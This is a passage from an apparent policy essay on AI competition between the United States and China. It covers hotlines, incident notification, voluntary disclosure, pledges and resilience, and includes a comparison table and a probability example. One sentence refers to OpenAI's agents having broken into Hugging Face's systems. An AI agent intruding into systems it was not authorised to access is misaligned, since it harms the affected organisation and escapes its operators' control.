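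Uncertainty can also restrain the state that is racing ahead. Delaney compares this to NATO's airspace, where no one has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. An American government that didn't know how much China would tolerate might likewise stay well short of the limit. Private companies might not, since their managers may know little about what alarms Beijing.

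### Measures that need less observation

During the Cold War, governments also used modest arrangements, known as confidence-building measures, to keep misunderstandings from leading to war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct "hotline" in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1988 of planned launches of long-range missiles. None of these agreements required inspectors. The table compares possible AI versions of these measures with two proposals from the debate over MAIM.

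| Measure | Observation needed | Mistake it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | None | Attacking before asking for an explanation | The other side can lie |
| Incident notification | Each state must know what its own companies' systems have done | Taking an accident for an attack | A company may not notice the incident |
| Voluntary disclosure | Some independent way to check the claim | Taking commercial growth for a bid for dominance | Companies can leave out their most important work |
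| Pledge not to attack AI projects | Little, until someone breaks it | Striking first out of fear | Hard to believe in a crisis |
| Red line at chip factories or large clusters | Factories, chips and large sites | Reacting too late to an advance | Would also restrict harmless uses |

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese data centre instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for American sabotage. A quick explanation might have calmed the situation, but OpenAI would have had to discover the break-in first.

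A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before officers established that the rocket was harmless.

Voluntary disclosure is more useful if outsiders can check part of it. Suppose American analysts have a 20 per cent suspicion about a large Chinese chip purchase, and the buyer then says it is for a cloud service. If 90 per cent of honest buyers and 45 per cent of deceptive ones would say this, the suspicion falls only to 11 per cent, still above the 10 per cent threshold in the first example. If the buyer instead points to paying customers whom the analysts can contact, and only 20 per cent of deceptive buyers could do this, the suspicion falls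 to 5 per cent. This doesn't prove that every chip serves those customers, but it may be enough to prevent an attack.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence, enough continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and keep functioning. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Resilience lowers L, because a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less to lose by waiting. It also reduces what an attacker can expect to gain from sabotage.

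However, some forms of resilience would make misjudgement more likely. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would protect it from attack but make it harder for a rival to see that nothing alarming was happening there. Delaney notes that a government that wanted MAIM to work might instead avoid the strongest computer security, so that rivals could see into its projects and sabotage them without missiles. Criminals could use the same weaknesses to steal the models. Backups, spare equipment and a more robust power grid would avoid both problems, because they limit the damage from an attack without hiding anything.
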